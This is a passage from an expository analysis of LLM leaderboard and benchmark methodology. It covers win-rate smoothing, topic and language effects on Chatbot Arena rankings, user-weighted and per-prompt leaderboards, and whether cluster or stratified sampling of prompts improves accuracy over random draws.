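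smoothed win rate = (wins + a) / (wins + losses + a + b)

For example, if a and b are both 10, the win rate for a 5–0 record falls from 100% to 60% (15/25), while the rate for minimax-m1's 138–30 record falls only from 82% to 79%.

Smoothing can also affect the correlations. In this example, the imaginary votes pull every model towards 50%. If they pulled each model towards its own overall win rate, a category with few votes would reproduce the overall ranking almost automatically. Home maintenance is presumably one of the smaller categories, so part of its very high correlation could come from this second kind of smoothing.

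Smoothing keeps tiny samples from producing extreme values, but it adds no information. Without ties, the margin of error in a middle-level category of average size is about 12 points. If the models' win rates were spread evenly between 30% and 65%, 12 points would equal about 18 places, so one model's jump into the top five could be luck. Three models from the same family are much less likely to all be lucky in the same category.

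In *Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification*, Avelar Menendez, Liu and Dai (2026) put confidence intervals on the ranks of ten of the models in the same data. They compared every pair of models and counted only differences that were statistically clear. If two of the ten models are clearly better than a given model and three are clearly worse, its rank is between 3 and 7.

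Instead of clusters, this analysis uses LMArena's labels, which give each prompt any of ten tags: code, creative writing, mathematics and seven that match BenchBuilder's quality criteria. The statistical model gives each chatbot a baseline score and a fixed adjustment, up or down, for each tag. The table shows each chatbot's estimated rank on prompts with a single tag, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

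| Model | Code | Creative writing | Mathematics | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Max | 1 (1–4) | 6 (1–10) | 1 (1–7) | 10 (6–10) |
| ChatGPT-4o | 2 (1–4) | 4 (1–7) | 3 (1–7) | 3 (2–9) |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3 (1–6) | 1 (1–7) | 5 (1–8) | 2 (2–9) |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 4 (1–8) | 5 (1–8) | 4 (1–7) | 5 (2–9) |
| Grok-4 | 5 (3–8) | 2 (1–6) | 2 (1–7) | 1 (1–1) |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 10 (9–10) | 9 (6–10) | 9 (7–10) | 8 (2–10) |

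Many of the apparent changes in rank could be noise, because the intervals for code and creative writing overlap for all ten models. Some differences are clear, though. Qwen-Max ranks between first and fourth on code but no higher than sixth on prompts tagged only for specificity.

Rankings differ more when tags are combined. Grok-4 ranks tenth and last on a mixture that represents complex coding, but first on a creative mixture, and each interval contains only that one rank. These results depend on the assumption that the effects of tags add up. A coding prompt that is also complex may favour different models than we would expect from the two effects separately.

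### Win rates depend on the opponents

Arena Explorer shows similar shifts in data from the summer of 2024. Tang and colleagues found that Claude did better than Gemini in their Tech Programming category but worse in Creative Writing. Deepseek-coder-v2, a model specialised in code, ranked lower in Creative Writing than in Tech Programming.

Win rates for three models varied across narrow topics. Claude 3.5 did best on web development and on Linux and shell scripting. Gemini 1.5 was strongest on business strategy and noticeably weaker on songwriting and playlists. GPT-4o was fairly steady but did worse on business strategy. Within Creative Writing, Gemini did especially well on parody adventures set in the video game Genshin Impact. Prompts on a topic that specific may come from a handful of users, in which case the win rate mostly reflects their taste.

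Tang and colleagues warn against comparing these win rates across models, because the models faced different opponents. For the broad categories they used Bradley–Terry scores, which take the opponents into account. In this method the probability that model A beats model B depends only on the gap between their scores:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((score of B − score of A)/400))

A model with a score of 1300 wins 50% of the time against opponents that all score 1300. A weaker model with a score of 1250 wins 64% of the time against opponents that all score 1150. Ranking the two by win rate would put the weaker model first.

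The warning also applies to Jung and colleagues' rankings, which order models by win rate. It matters less for their main finding, because if a model meets roughly the same mix of opponents in every category, those opponents affect its category rank and its overall rank in much the same way. The direction in which a model moves between its overall rank and its category rank is therefore more trustworthy than its exact place, such as 19th for minimax-m1.

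### Language as a rival explanation

Moondra, Lanka and colleagues (2026), in *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading*, analysed the same LMArena release and concluded that language affects model rankings much more than task does. They grouped the votes separately by LMArena's task tags and by language, then fitted a Bradley–Terry ranking to each group with at least 50 votes. The rankings by task stayed close to the overall one, but in the rankings by language the gaps between the best and worst models were far larger and the order changed. Grok-4, one of the top five models overall, came last of 52 in the Afro-Asiatic languages, a family that includes Arabic and Hebrew.

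The result for tasks doesn't contradict Jung and colleagues. The ten tags are broad and overlap, and a tag such as "real world" probably covers most of the log, so its ranking can't differ much from the overall one. Jung and colleagues' 53 categories are much narrower. They also combine prompts in all languages, so a category's unusual ranking could come partly from the languages its users write in.

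The result for languages is uncertain because fifty votes are too few to rank 52 models, which form 1,326 possible pairs. With so few votes, a model that happened to win its only comparison can get an extreme score, which widens the gaps. Moondra and colleagues also tested each ranking on the same votes they had fitted it to, which makes rankings fitted to small groups look more accurate than they are. Random groups of votes produced smaller gaps than the language groups, but this addresses these problems only if the random groups were equally small.

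One proposed remedy is to replace the single ranking with a small set of rankings. A vote counts as covered if at least one ranking in the set gives the winning model a high enough probability of winning. Five rankings covered over 96% of the votes, compared with 21% for the overall ranking. This test is easy to pass because any ranking with wide gaps between models' scores, together with its exact reverse, would cover every vote. The 96% figure therefore doesn't show that users fall into five groups.

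However, if language has a large effect on the ranking, keeping only English prompts changes it more than any later choice of topic weights.

### Reweighting benchmarks with known answers

An earlier experiment changed the weights directly. Ailem, Marazopoulou and colleagues (2024), in *Examining the robustness of LLM evaluation to the distributional assumptions of benchmarks*, used four benchmarks that predate today's chat tests, with 8 to 14 models on each:

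- ANLI asks whether a statement follows from a passage.
- HellaSwag asks for the most likely continuation of a description.
- CommonsenseQA has multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge.
- CNN/Daily Mail asks for summaries of news stories, which a program scores by their overlap in wording with a reference summary.

Ailem and colleagues clustered questions that similar sets of models answered correctly, instead of using embeddings. A question about tennis and one about ice hockey could end up in the same cluster because the same models failed at the arithmetic in both. On the first three benchmarks, the average silhouette was between 0.52 and 0.61, compared with 0.21 to 0.29 after the researchers shuffled the results. On CNN/Daily Mail, the difference was small (0.25 against 0.21).

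They then reweighted the questions in three ways. One kept only the most central question of each cluster, another gave more weight to questions far from the cluster's centre, and the third gave more weight to questions near it. Some models moved as many as five places in the rankings.

That is a large shift among at most 14 models, but it provides little evidence about the effect of topic weights. The second and third schemes shift emphasis within each cluster but leave its total weight unchanged. The first changes the balance between clusters, but it also shrinks the benchmark to one question per cluster, and rankings based on so few questions would be unstable regardless of topic balance.

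In another experiment, Ailem and colleagues drew 100,000 sets of random weights, with a separate weight for every question. Scores varied by up to 10% on the first three benchmarks and up to 3% on CNN/Daily Mail. The top two models changed places in about half of the draws on ANLI, but in less than 0.01% on CNN/Daily Mail.

These figures mostly measure ordinary sampling error. Giving every question an independent random weight is almost the same as bootstrapping a confidence interval. If a model answers 80% of 1,200 questions correctly, its score under such weights has a standard deviation of about 1.2 points, and the highest and lowest scores in 100,000 draws differ by about 10 points. The reversals on ANLI therefore show that its top two models were practically tied.

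Changing the topic mix raises or lowers the weights of many related questions together, which can move scores much more. Suppose the same benchmark has ten equal-sized topics, and the model's accuracy varies between them with a standard deviation of 15 points. Drawing one random weight per topic would give the overall score a standard deviation of about 4.5 points, almost four times as much. To test a ranking against different topic mixes, a builder should draw the weights by topic.

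### Publishing one ranking with stated weights

One option is to keep a single ranking and state the weight of each topic, so that readers can judge whether the mix suits them. Because everyone uses the same list, it is easy to compare models and hard for a developer to pick a favourable mix.

Topic weights are hard to choose because neither the topics' shares of the chat log nor equal weights are neutral. Many readers will also look only at the order of the models and ignore the weights. Ailem and colleagues suggest routinely reporting how rankings change under random weights. With weights drawn by topic, a publisher could report that one model beats another under 95% of plausible mixes, or under only 55%.

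*Pluralistic Leaderboards* (Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues, 2026) keeps the single list but changes the rule that produces it. A weighted average can fill the top places with models that suit the largest group of users. The new rule aims for "local stability", which limits the share of users who prefer any one model outside the top k to every model in it. The limit is on the order of 1/k, or roughly a fifth of users for a top five. If a quarter of users strongly prefer a model for creative writing, the top five should therefore include that model or another they like as much.

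This protects sizeable minorities without requiring anyone to set topic weights. But the top few models are then chosen to serve different users, so a reader can't assume that the first is better than the third for a given task. The number of comparisons needed per user also grows roughly in proportion to k. In Chatbot Arena's early data, the average user cast fewer than three votes.

### Letting users set the weights

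Jung and colleagues prefer to give users control over the topic mix. Their interface shows a tree of categories on the left and the models on the right. Users can select categories, remove subcategories and double the weight of some categories, and the ranking updates immediately. Clicking on a result opens the prompts behind it. A team building a tutoring app, for instance, could drop software development and advanced mathematics and give more weight to explanations for teenagers.

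Ten people who had developed or evaluated AI models tried the interface in 45-minute sessions. Each had to choose one of ten models for a particular use. One participant had considered Claude Opus the best model but found that Gemini Pro did better on the categories they had chosen. Another thought a broad category was relevant until they opened it and saw subcategories unrelated to their work.

Some participants also noticed when the evidence was weak. One saw that a Kimi model had won 100% of its comparisons in a mathematics education category and dismissed the result because the sample was small. Another added related categories to get more votes. These participants averaged 5.5 years' experience, and less experienced users may not be as careful. The study shows that people can use such a tool and find it helpful, but it didn't test whether they chose better models with it than with the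 ordinary leaderboard.

Jung and colleagues acknowledge that users may choose weights that reflect narrow aims, poor understanding or their organisation's biases. A company could also search for weights that rank its own model first, and it would probably find them because there are 400 clusters with few votes in each.

New weights also can't correct the votes. Jung and colleagues had two language models grade answers to mathematics questions with a definite solution, and kept the 2,143 cases where they agreed. In 23% of these, one answer was right and the other wrong, and users chose the right one only 74% of the time. Even a ranking based only on mathematics therefore reflects which answers people liked, which makes it a poor guide to choosing a model for a tax calculator.

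### Predicting a ranking for each prompt

User-set weights need enough votes in every category, and narrow subjects rarely have them. *Prompt-to-Leaderboard* (Frick, Chen and colleagues, 2025) estimates that a stable ranking takes 3,000 to 5,000 votes. SQL questions make up only 0.6% of Chatbot Arena's prompts, so collecting that many SQL votes would take 500,000 to 830,000 votes in total.

They trained a language model on up to 1.5 million votes to read a prompt and predict every chatbot's Bradley–Terry score on it, so their method needs no categories. To rank the chatbots for one user, the system predicts scores for each prompt in the user's history, converts them into win probabilities, averages these over the prompts and fits a single ranking to the averages. If 70% of the user's prompts are about SQL, those prompts get 70% of the weight.

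Frick and colleagues' method predicted users' choices much better than the overall leaderboard did on 41,507 votes it had not seen in training. This is good evidence that the best model depends on the prompt, because a method that had learned only noise would fail on new votes. With 100 to 250 prompts from a category, the method's ranking came about as close as possible to one calculated from that category's votes. However, they showed this for Chinese and mathematics, which both have plenty of training votes. The method may do worse on the rare subjects where users need it most.

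A router that used the predictions to send each prompt to the chatbot with the highest predicted score took first place on Chatbot Arena in January 2025. It scored 1389, ahead of the best single model at 1364. A 25-point gap corresponds to winning about 54% of direct comparisons, so matching models to prompts brought a modest gain. In each router's weakest category, the gap to the best single model was up to 51 points, which corresponds to a win rate of about 57%.

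In *Personalized Benchmarking*, Gârbacea, Wang and Tan (2026) calculated a separate ranking for each of 115 active Chatbot Arena users, using a 2023 dataset with 20 models. The average correlation with the overall ranking was 0.43 with Elo ratings, which update after every vote, and 0.04 with Bradley–Terry scores. They conclude that the overall ranking misleads most users.

Noise could explain much of this. The average user had about 59 prompts, or only about six comparisons per model. Both methods also used the same votes from the same people, so the difference between 0.43 and 0.04 comes from the calculation. Gârbacea and colleagues predicted users' Elo ratings from their topics and writing style with 35% less error than by assuming everyone was average. That suggests some real differences between users, but the test covered only 18 people, and the researchers had used the same 18 to choose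 their predictor's design.

Arena has since turned per-prompt prediction into a product. Arena's *Introducing Max* describes a router trained on more than five million votes, a version of which ranked first overall with a score of 1500. In October 2026, Arena released a version for AI agents that it says costs 37% less than top models. The leaderboard has become customisable in a more limited way. Arena's *March 2026* (2026) lists columns that users can show or hide, including price, total votes and the range of ranks a model might hold, but it doesn't list topic weights.

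## What cluster sampling adds over random sampling

Building a benchmark from clusters takes more work than drawing prompts at random, so it should produce a better test of the same size to justify the effort. The most direct evidence comes from Li and colleagues, who compared BenchBuilder's benchmarks with random draws from the same logs. BenchBuilder's sets did much better, but their prompts had also passed a quality filter, so the comparison doesn't show what the clusters contributed.

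### Tests against random sets

Li and colleagues ran three comparisons, all with models from 2024 or earlier. The first compared Arena-Hard-Auto with two random sets of 500 prompts from the 75,000 left after cleaning. The judge compared each pair of answers once instead of twice, always with the baseline's answer first. The second compared Wild-Hard-Auto, the benchmark built from WildChat, with 250 random WildChat prompts. The third used Llama-3-70B-Instruct instead of GPT-4-Turbo to score prompts, which produced a benchmark called Llama-Hard-Auto.

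| Prompt set | Confidence agreement | Separability | Spearman correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arena-Hard-Auto | 84.2% | 80.5% | 94.7% |
| First random set | 57.5% | 74.7% | 64.7% |
| Second random set | 66.1% | 76.3% | 72.5% |
| Wild-Hard-Auto | 88.6% | 86.7% | 91.5% |
| Random WildChat set | 36.4% | 75.6% | 45.5% |
| Llama-Hard-Auto | 86.0% | 84.4% | 96.4% |
| First random set | 55.8% | 68.9% | 73.3% |
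| Second random set | 58.1% | 64.4% | 70.9% |

The gain in confidence agreement is too large to be luck. The two random sets in the first comparison differ by 8.6 points, and Arena-Hard-Auto beats the better one by 18.1 points. The gain in separability is much smaller. Of the 190 possible pairs of the twenty models, Arena-Hard-Auto separated 153, while the random sets separated 142 and 145.

The random sets therefore failed mainly by ranking pairs of models in the wrong order. The WildChat percentages are consistent with a test of ten models, which form 45 pairs, 44 of them separated by the human votes. If so, the random set separated 34 pairs, 25 in the same order as the votes and 9 in the opposite order.

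Chance rarely reverses a pair whose confidence intervals don't overlap, so a larger random sample would probably have reversed most of those nine pairs too. WildChat's users may ask for different things than LMArena's, but that can't explain the first random Arena set, which must have reversed at least about ten of its 142 pairs using prompts from the same site as the votes. On ordinary prompts, the judge probably favors different answers than the voters do. Covering more topics wouldn't change that, but a quality filter might, because a prompt with precise requirements gives the judge more to check.

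### Separating the filter from the clusters

Li and colleagues found a wider gap between strong and weak models on prompts with higher quality scores, which is some evidence for the filter by itself. They report no similar test of the clusters.

Such a test would apply the same filter to both sets. One set would contain 500 prompts drawn at random from all those that passed, and the other would contain two prompts from each of 250 clusters. At $20 per model, testing 20 models on one set costs about $400, so testing them on ten sets of each kind would cost about $8,000. The repeats are necessary because one random set can beat another by almost nine points.

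Random and clustered sets would also differ in subject mix, because a subject's share depends on its number of prompts in a random set and its number of clusters in a clustered one. If the clustered sets agreed better with human votes, the cause could be the subject mix rather than more precise measurement. Weighting both sets to the same subject shares would separate the two effects. Raju and colleagues' comparison of hand-defined categories with Arena-Hard-Auto can't settle the question, because several other things also differed.

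*SPEED-Bench* (2026) compares random sampling with an algorithm that maximises diversity, although it does so for speculative decoding, a technique that speeds up a language model by having a smaller one draft several tokens at a time. It drew ten benchmarks with each method, using the same pools and the same number of prompts per category, then checked how consistently they ranked the categories from easy to hard. With seven-token drafts, the rankings varied about one-fourteenth as much across the diverse benchmarks as across the random ones.

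This shows that the selection is stable, but not that it is accurate. A builder who picked the same 500 prompts every time would get no disagreement, even if those prompts were unrepresentative. The experiment also ranked categories of prompts rather than models.

### When stratified sampling reduces error

In a random sample, the share of coding prompts varies from draw to draw. Proportional stratified sampling fixes each group's share in advance and so removes this source of error. For a random draw of n prompts, the variance of the overall win rate is

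variance = (1/n) × [ Σ w(d) × σ²(d) + Σ w(d) × (r(d) − r)² ]

In this formula, w(d) is the share of group d, r(d) is its win rate, σ²(d) is the variance of single results within it, and r is the overall win rate. The first sum measures how much results vary within groups, and the second measures how much win rates differ between groups. Proportional stratified sampling removes the second sum.

Suppose a model wins 30%, 50% and 70% of comparisons in three groups of equal size. If there are no ties, a group with win rate r has variance r(1 − r), which gives 0.21, 0.25 and 0.21. The average variance within groups is then 0.223, and the variance between groups is 0.027. With 500 prompts, sampling equally from each group instead of at random lowers the standard error from 2.24 percentage points to 2.11, about the same reduction as adding 60 prompts to the random sample. If the win rates are 45%,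 50% and 55%, the standard error falls only from 2.24 to 2.23, equivalent to adding about three prompts.

The gain is small because most of the variance comes from individual wins and losses within each group. Some of that is luck in a single answer, which no grouping of prompts can remove. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) works through an example in which a model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across questions. Two-thirds of the variance then comes from luck in the answers and one-third from the choice of questions. Even grouping questions perfectly by difficulty could remove only that third. Averaging two answers per question would also remove a third of the variance, but it requires twice as many answers.

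Stratification can help far more when groups differ a lot and individual results vary little by chance. Wang, Whitworth and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-based Relevance Assessment for Web-Scale Search Evaluation at Pinterest*, measured how well search results matched users' queries. They divided the queries by interest, such as beauty or art, and by popularity. With 2,000 queries, the estimated standard deviation fell from 0.184 under random sampling to 0.096. This is a 48% reduction, although the paper reports it as 52%, which is the share that remained.

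Part of this gain came from oversampling some groups relative to their size. The score for each query also combines relevance grades for 25 results, so it is much less noisy than a single win or loss. Wang and colleagues tried several ways of forming the groups, and BERTopic clusters reduced the variance most, but they chose an existing in-house classifier because it was easier to integrate and run at scale. These results are good evidence that topic clusters can make useful groups, but we shouldn't expect a gain of that size on a chat benchmark scored by wins and losses.

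### Drawing from only some of the clusters

According to the 2025 paper on Arena-Hard-Auto, its builders picked 250 clusters at random and drew two prompts from each. This is two-stage sampling, in which similarity within a cluster can increase the error. If two prompts about OpenCV tend to give the same result, the second adds less information than a prompt on a new subject would.

The usual measure of this similarity is the intra-cluster correlation, ρ. It is 1 if results within a cluster are always identical, and 0 if they are no more alike than results from different clusters. It equals the share of the total variance that lies between clusters, so the groups with win rates of 30%, 50% and 70% have a ρ of 0.027/0.25, or about 0.11.

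When a builder draws m prompts from each of a few clusters out of a very large number, the variance is larger than in a random draw by a factor of

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

With m = 2 and ρ = 0.1, the variance rises by 10% and the standard error goes from 2.24 points to 2.35. The 500 prompts give the same precision as about 455 independent ones.

The factor is smaller if the sample includes a large share of the clusters that the score should represent. With f for that share, and with large clusters of equal size, it becomes

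1 − ρ + m × ρ × (1 − f)

For Arena-Hard-Auto, f depends on which published account is right and on what readers want the score to represent. The table assumes ρ = 0.1 and a win rate of 50%.

| Design | Variance compared with a random draw | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Only 250 clusters passed, and all are in the sample | 0.9 | 2.12 |
| 500 clusters passed, and a random 250 are in the sample | 1.0 | 2.24 |
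| The score should also represent a very large number of other topics | 1.1 | 2.35 |

If the April 2024 blog post is right that only 250 clusters passed, the design is ordinary stratified sampling and slightly reduces the error. If slightly more than 500 passed, the gain and the loss almost cancel. In that case, taking one prompt from each of 500 clusters would have lowered the factor to about 0.9 without adding prompts. But with only one prompt per cluster, a builder can't measure how similar results are within a cluster.

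### Error bars for correlated prompts

Most confidence intervals treat prompts as independent. These intervals are slightly too wide after proportional sampling from every cluster, because they include variation between clusters that the design has already removed. They are too narrow after two-stage sampling if the score is meant to represent topics outside the sample.

Miller recommends clustered standard errors for questions that come in related groups:

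clustered SE² = ordinary SE² + (1/n²) × Σ (s(i) − s̄) × (s(j) − s̄)

The sum runs over all ordered pairs of different questions i and j in the same cluster, where s(i) is the score on question i and s̄ is the average score. A pair increases the error if both scores are on the same side of the average and reduces it if they are on opposite sides.

For a benchmark of 250 pairs and a win rate of 50%, two matching results contribute 0.25 and two different ones contribute −0.25. If 55% of the pairs match, ρ is 0.1 and the formula gives the same 10% increase in variance as before. A builder can therefore estimate ρ by counting matches, but with 250 pairs the standard error is about 0.06, so a ρ of 0.1 is hard to distinguish from zero using one model's results.

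Miller measured much larger effects on three question sets, using Anthropic's models:

| Test | What related questions share | Questions per cluster | Clustered SE divided by ordinary SE |
|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | A passage of text | About 16 | 3.05 |
| MGSM | The same mathematics problem in different languages | 10 | 1.88 |
| RACE-H | A passage of text | About 3 | 1.10 |

Two chat prompts on the same topic usually have less in common than two translations of the same problem. With only two prompts per cluster, the standard error rises by at most 41%, even if every pair gives identical results. Correcting for clustering matters more when a builder draws dozens of prompts from a few clusters.

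*evalci* (2026) describes a Python library that calculates clustered error bars. It links the threefold increase to repeated answers to the same question, but in Miller's data the increase comes from different questions about the same passage. Repeated measurements of one item also need clustered error bars. Arena-Hard-Auto has such measurements because its judge normally evaluates each pair of answers in both orders.

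Li and colleagues describe the bootstrap behind their confidence intervals inconsistently. In the appendix they resample prompts, but in the main text they resample comparisons. If the software resamples the 1,000 verdicts separately, it treats two judgments of the same answers as independent. If those two judgments have a correlation of 0.7, the true standard error would be 30% larger than the reported one. Two prompts sharing a topic would have a much smaller effect at a ρ of 0.1.

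Neither version accounts for the topic clusters. Redrawing whole clusters would fix this by keeping both prompts and all four verdicts together. For models near 50%, the published intervals extend about 2.5 points on each side. A ρ of 0.1 would widen them to 2.6 points on each side, which would change separability for very few pairs of models.

Comparing models prompt by prompt would help far more than clustering does. All the models answer the same prompts, so a hard prompt tends to lower several scores at once. Miller gives the standard error of the difference between models A and B as

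SE(A − B)² = SE(A)² + SE(B)² − 2 × SE(A) × SE(B) × correlation

If two models' scores each have a standard error of 2.24 points and the correlation between their results is 0.5, the difference between the scores has a standard error of 2.24 points, compared with 3.16 if a builder ignores the pairing. With the pairing included, a gap of 4.4 points is statistically significant at the 95% level. Separability, which requires that the two models' 95% intervals don't overlap, needs a gap of 8.8 points.

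Pairing also reduces how much stratification can improve a ranking. If two models both win 30%, 50% and 70% of the time in three groups, the gap between them is zero in every group, so fixing each group's share of the prompts doesn't make the estimate of that gap more precise. Stratification improves the comparison only when one model's lead varies by topic, which is also the only case in which domain weights can change the ranking.

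### Does topic predict performance?

Stratifying by topic therefore helps only if prompts that are close in embedding space produce similar results. Ailem and colleagues tested this on the four benchmarks they also used for reweighting. They embedded the prompts with OpenAI's ada-2 model and recorded each language model's result on each prompt. For each prompt, they used a regression to test whether its nearest neighbours in meaning were also the prompts on which the same models succeeded or failed. They compared the results with 1,000 shuffled versions of the data.

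Only CNN/Daily Mail, the summarisation test, showed a significant link between subject and model performance. Models did about equally well on different stories about the same subject, such as the economy or global warming. Ailem and colleagues point out that summaries score higher on this test when they contain the right names and entities, which may explain why subject matters there.

ANLI showed no link between the text of a question and performance. But the people who wrote the questions had also explained why a model got each one wrong, and the embeddings of those explanations did predict performance. HellaSwag and CommonsenseQA showed no strong link between question text and performance, possibly because the embeddings reflected the wording of the answer choices more than the reasoning involved.

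Topic may still matter in a chat log, because a log mixes debugging, poems and travel plans, whereas each of the four benchmarks contains one type of task. A weak link would also have been easier to detect in CNN/Daily Mail, which had graded scores, than in the other three, which recorded only right or wrong. LMArena's vote-based rankings by category, and Frick and colleagues' predictions for single prompts, are better evidence that some chat topics favour particular models. The test gives more reason to doubt narrow clusters, because dividing coding into forty topics adds little precision if the same models fail on all forty for the same reason.

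Ailem and colleagues also compared a diverse selection with a random one. To build the diverse selection, they started with one prompt and repeatedly added the prompt least similar to those already chosen. On ANLI, every model scored about 50% on the first 400 of the 1,200 prompts, so that subset was of little use for ranking them. HellaSwag and CommonsenseQA gave similar results. Scores on random subsets stayed close to scores on the full benchmark in all four tests.

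This method deliberately picks unusual prompts, so it is a harsher test than taking typical prompts from each cluster, but it still shows that a more varied sample can be less accurate. Using task-focused embeddings, however, Li, Shi and colleagues found that clustering had an advantage with ten prompts, which had disappeared by 100.

### Grouping prompts by model results

To find prompts that produce similar results, a builder can group them by those results directly. *tinyBenchmarks* (Maia Polo, Weber et al., 2024) represents each question by a list of which earlier models answered it correctly, runs k-means on these lists, and keeps the question nearest each centre. It then weights each kept question by the size of its cluster, so a question that represents 30 out of 1,000 has a weight of 3%.

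Their second method uses item response theory, which test designers developed for human exams. It estimates the abilities of each model, θ, along with the abilities that each question requires, α, and its difficulty, β:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−α·θ + β))

With a single ability, α = 2 and β = 1, a model with θ = 1 has a 73% chance of a correct answer and one with θ = 0 has a 27% chance. Questions with similar values of α and β go into the same cluster, whatever their subject. The fitted formula can also predict results on questions a model hasn't answered.

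With 100 questions per test, the best versions estimated a model's full score to within about 2 points on average. The full MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, has about 14,000 questions. For a model that answers 60% correctly, the average error from 100 random questions would be about 3.9 points, roughly twice as large. Random sampling would need about 400 questions to match the best versions.

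Li, Ma and colleagues (2024) provide the most useful comparison of grouping methods in *Active Evaluation Acquisition for Efficient LLM Benchmarking*. They selected 100 prompts each from AlpacaEval and MMLU, 200 each from HELM-Lite and the Open LLM Leaderboard (two collections of mostly factual and reasoning tests), and 40 of the 80 MT-Bench prompts, for which they had human votes. They measured how far a model's estimated score was from its score on the full set. The table gives the error in points, first for a plain average of the selected results and then after a prediction model filled in the missing ones.

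| Selection method | AlpacaEval | HELM-Lite | Open LLM | MMLU | MT-Bench prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 1.2 / 0.5 | 7.9 / 3.8 | 4.3 / 2.2 | 4.2 / 1.8 | 3.6 / 5.2 |
| Embedding clusters | 2.3 / 0.6 | 11.6 / 5.1 | 2.9 / 2.4 | 2.9 / 2.0 | 3.2 / 5.2 |
| Clusters by past scores | 14.1 / 0.4 | 5.1 / 5.4 | 8.6 / 3.1 | 4.8 / 1.4 | 3.7 / 5.4 |
| Clusters by item response theory | 6.9 / 0.3 | 6.0 / 4.4 | 3.7 / 2.6 | 4.1 / 1.5 | 4.2 / 5.7 |
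| Chosen separately for each model | 6.4 / 0.1 | 8.1 / 3.0 | 6.3 / 1.8 | 5.0 / 1.3 | 4.5 / 3.4 |

Embedding clusters didn't reliably beat random selection. With plain averages, they did better on three benchmarks and worse on two, and with predicted scores they were never better. On AlpacaEval, which is the closest match to the benchmarks discussed here because it has open-ended prompts and an LLM judge, their plain average had almost twice the error of a random draw. All the methods drew from the same pool, so differences in quality filtering don't affect the comparison. Unlike Arena-Hard-Auto, the clustering method tested here took the most central prompt from each cluster and aimed to reproduce the average of the full set.

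The plain averages apparently give each selected prompt the same weight within its dataset, however large its cluster. This probably explains the 14.1-point error on AlpacaEval when prompts are clustered by past scores, since a rare pattern of results counts as much as a common one. Chat benchmarks that draw equally from every cluster have the same problem.

Grouping by known datasets was more dependable. Drawing equally from the Open LLM Leaderboard's six datasets cut the plain-average error from 4.3 points to 2.3. The leaderboard's overall score weights each dataset equally although they differ greatly in size, so a uniform draw takes too few questions from the small ones. Drawing equally from MMLU's 57 subjects reduced the error only from 4.2 to 3.8, close to the modest gain expected in theory.

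Prediction contributed more than selection on MMLU. Adding predicted scores to random selection cut the error from 4.2 points to 1.8, and the best selection method lowered it to 1.3. That method uses reinforcement learning to pick each new prompt based on the model's results so far. It had the lowest error on every benchmark once prediction filled in the missing results, but different models answer different prompts, so there is no shared test set to publish.

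*AcTracer* (Huang, Song and colleagues, 2025) clusters prompts by the activity of a middle layer in the model under test, recorded just before the model starts its answer. The method draws more prompts from clusters whose results vary most and weights each cluster by its size. It had the lowest error in 26 of 32 combinations of models and tests.

One of the competing methods clusters embeddings of the models' answers, and AcTracer beat it in 28 of the 32 combinations. The published comparison has no random baseline, so it doesn't show how much either method gains over a random draw. AcTracer needs access to a model's internal activity, which rules out most commercial chatbots. Using a fixed eight clusters instead of choosing the number automatically raised its average error by 33% to 51% on the four general-purpose models.

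Giving more prompts to groups with more variable results is an old idea called Neyman allocation. If a model wins 50% of comparisons in one group and 90% in another of equal size, the standard deviations are 0.5 and 0.3, so the first group should get 62.5% of the prompts. For 500 prompts, this lowers the standard error only from 1.84 points with an equal split to 1.79.

*ReLE* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) applied this rule to a Chinese benchmark of 207,843 questions and cut the cost of testing by 70%. The resulting ranking of 50 models had a correlation of 0.96 with the ranking from the full set. But a plain random sample might have matched the full ranking just as well, since 30% of the questions is about 62,000, enough for a standard error of 0.2 points.

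Methods that use past results also become less reliable when new models differ from the old ones. Maia Polo and colleagues tested 40 models specialised in fields such as code, biology and finance. Clusters based on past correctness gave clearly worse estimates for these models, while estimates from clusters based on item response theory were only slightly worse. But when Li, Ma and colleagues formed clusters using open models and tested them on commercial ones, or the reverse, both kinds of cluster gave poor estimates.

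New prompts are a bigger obstacle for methods that depend on past results, because no model has answered them yet. Li, Ma and colleagues simulated this by hiding all past results for 15 of MMLU's subjects. Those methods never selected a question from the hidden subjects, while embedding clusters did and gave better estimates. A benchmark built from a fresh prompt log has no past results for any prompt, so its first version has to rely on embeddings, descriptions or a random draw. Once a few dozen models have answered the prompts, the builder can use their results to drop redundant prompts and choose better groups for the next version.
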